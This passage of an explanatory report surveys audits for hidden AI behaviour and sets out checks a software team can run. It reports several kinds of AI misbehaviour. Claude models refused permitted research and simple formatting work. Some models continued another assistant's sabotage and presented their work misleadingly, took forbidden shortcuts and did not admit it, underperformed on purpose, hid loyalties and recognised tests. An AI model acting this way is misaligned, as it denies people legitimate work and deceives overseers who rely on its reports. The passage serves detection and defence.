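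Tests of detection methods have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reused a model with a hidden goal that human teams had already investigated. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to admit it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Of these tests, this one is the closest to silent degradation.

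| Test | Auditor | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model with a hidden goal | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| The same model, in Anthropic's study | AI agent, single run | 13% |
| The same model, in Anthropic's study | Many agent runs combined | 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all 56 models | AI agent, chat only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all 56 models | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
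| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | AI agent, average over all tools | 22.2% |
| Taylor and colleagues, five models | Human team that couldn't train the models | 1 of 5 classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, five models | The same team, allowed to train them | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

The AuditBench figures are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. One of the benchmark's hidden behaviours is similar to the concern about rivals, in that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely detected this. On some versions of the model, an agent with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

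Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal calculations, helped less than expected. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Taylor and colleagues found that similar tools correctly identified one underperforming model but also raised false alarms.

False alarms were the main problem in that exercise. In the first phase, after 160 hours of work, the team wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full performance every time. But some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. That distinction may not matter to a company that runs the model itself and only wants good code.

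In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model almost never uncovered a hidden loyalty without knowing whom it served. Knowing this helped a great deal, but they still seldom succeeded. Checking the training data worked better, but usually only the developer has that data.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The method trains a small part of a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour needs less training. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When only 5% of the trainable parameters were used, it reached 64% of its fully trained score for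 that behaviour and 0% for two behaviours it wasn't known to have. The auditor must still guess the behaviour and be able to train the model, and Kane and colleagues haven't tested the method in a realistic audit.

### The UK institute's sabotage tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether finished models sabotage work without being trained to. It used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tasks gave each model chances to do poor work on research that would change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes its own. An AI judge flagged a few runs as sabotage, but every one that people checked in a sample was a false alarm.

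Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused many of the tasks, mostly because they objected to the purpose of the research. Sonnet also refused to help the institute's staff with simple formatting of text that described the tests. Refusals are a nuisance to a company that builds AI models, but the company can see them and take the work elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) expanded the institute's earlier tests to 297 scenarios. It again found no spontaneous sabotage in four newer Claude models, and the two most recent, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. In a separate test, each model took over a task that an earlier assistant had begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos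 Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work misleadingly in 65% of cases.

These tests covered safety research, so they provide little evidence about commercial code and none about instructions a vendor might add later. A model could also behave well because it recognises a test. All four models in the April study could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often suspected a simulation. More realistic tests help somewhat. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases, which raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

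The institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. Asking a model what it did is a weak substitute for reading its reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute caught GPT-5.4 taking forbidden shortcuts in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, and that most of the models it tested wouldn't admit to wrongdoing afterwards.

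### Logs, fixed versions and outside inspection

Customers can record everything a coding tool sends from their machines. Souly and colleagues did this with Claude Code by routing its requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the tool and the vendor. Such a log would contain the altered punctuation that Claude Code used as a hidden marker, but not anything added later on the server, as the fake tools apparently were. Logs cost little to keep, but customers have to protect them because they can contain passwords and private code.

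Version pinning means choosing a specific dated version of a model and harness instead of the newest one. It makes changes easier to trace, and it would have delayed some of the changes behind Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, which shipped in the harness. But pinning doesn't freeze the vendor's filters, hidden instructions or hardware, and the team has to install security fixes by hand.

A team can detect changes on the server by rerunning a fixed set of tasks every week. Reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% takes nearly 300 independent tasks in each run, by the same formula as before, though comparing results task by task reduces the number somewhat. A fall shows that something changed, but not whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate decision.

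Outside testing cannot prove that a hosted service has no hidden filter. Running an open model privately, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, rules out filters on the vendor's server but not behavior trained into the model. Otherwise, the vendor has to disclose its filters or let someone inspect them. An inspector would need the list of filters and hidden instructions, the rules that trigger them, and counts of how often they act on each type of customer. None of the outside tests described here had that access. METR, for example, relied partly on what Anthropic told it when assessing Mythos 5.2.

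Large customers can ask for some of this in a contract, including a promise to announce any restriction that lowers the quality of answers. Such a promise gives the customer a legal claim if a hidden filter is discovered, but it doesn't help the customer find one.

### An order of checks for a software team

A small team can't do all of these checks, and most of them would be wasted effort for a company with no reason to think a vendor is treating it differently. The checks that take the least effort should come first, because they also catch ordinary bugs and unwanted dependencies, which are far more likely than sabotage.

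1. **Before the agent starts**, write down the budget, expected traffic and existing suppliers, and ask it to compare at least two services. For the shop's queue, ask for an open standard such as AMQP.
2. **For every change**, run tests and static analysis, and record the model, the harness version and any new outside service.
3. **For code that handles money, logins or private data**, add a review by another vendor's model, with the author's name removed, and have a person read the result.
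4. **Every month**, read through the provider inventory and estimate what it would cost to leave the largest supplier.
5. **After an update or a run of bad answers**, repeat the fixed set of tasks, try the previous harness version, and check the vendor's incident reports.
6. **If the problem seems to affect only one customer or subject**, run a paired test on that subject, with placebo names and a separate account. Decide the number of samples and the grading rules before looking at any results.
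7. **If the difference persists**, give the prompts, answers and logs to the vendor and to an independent tester, and move the affected work to another model in the meantime.
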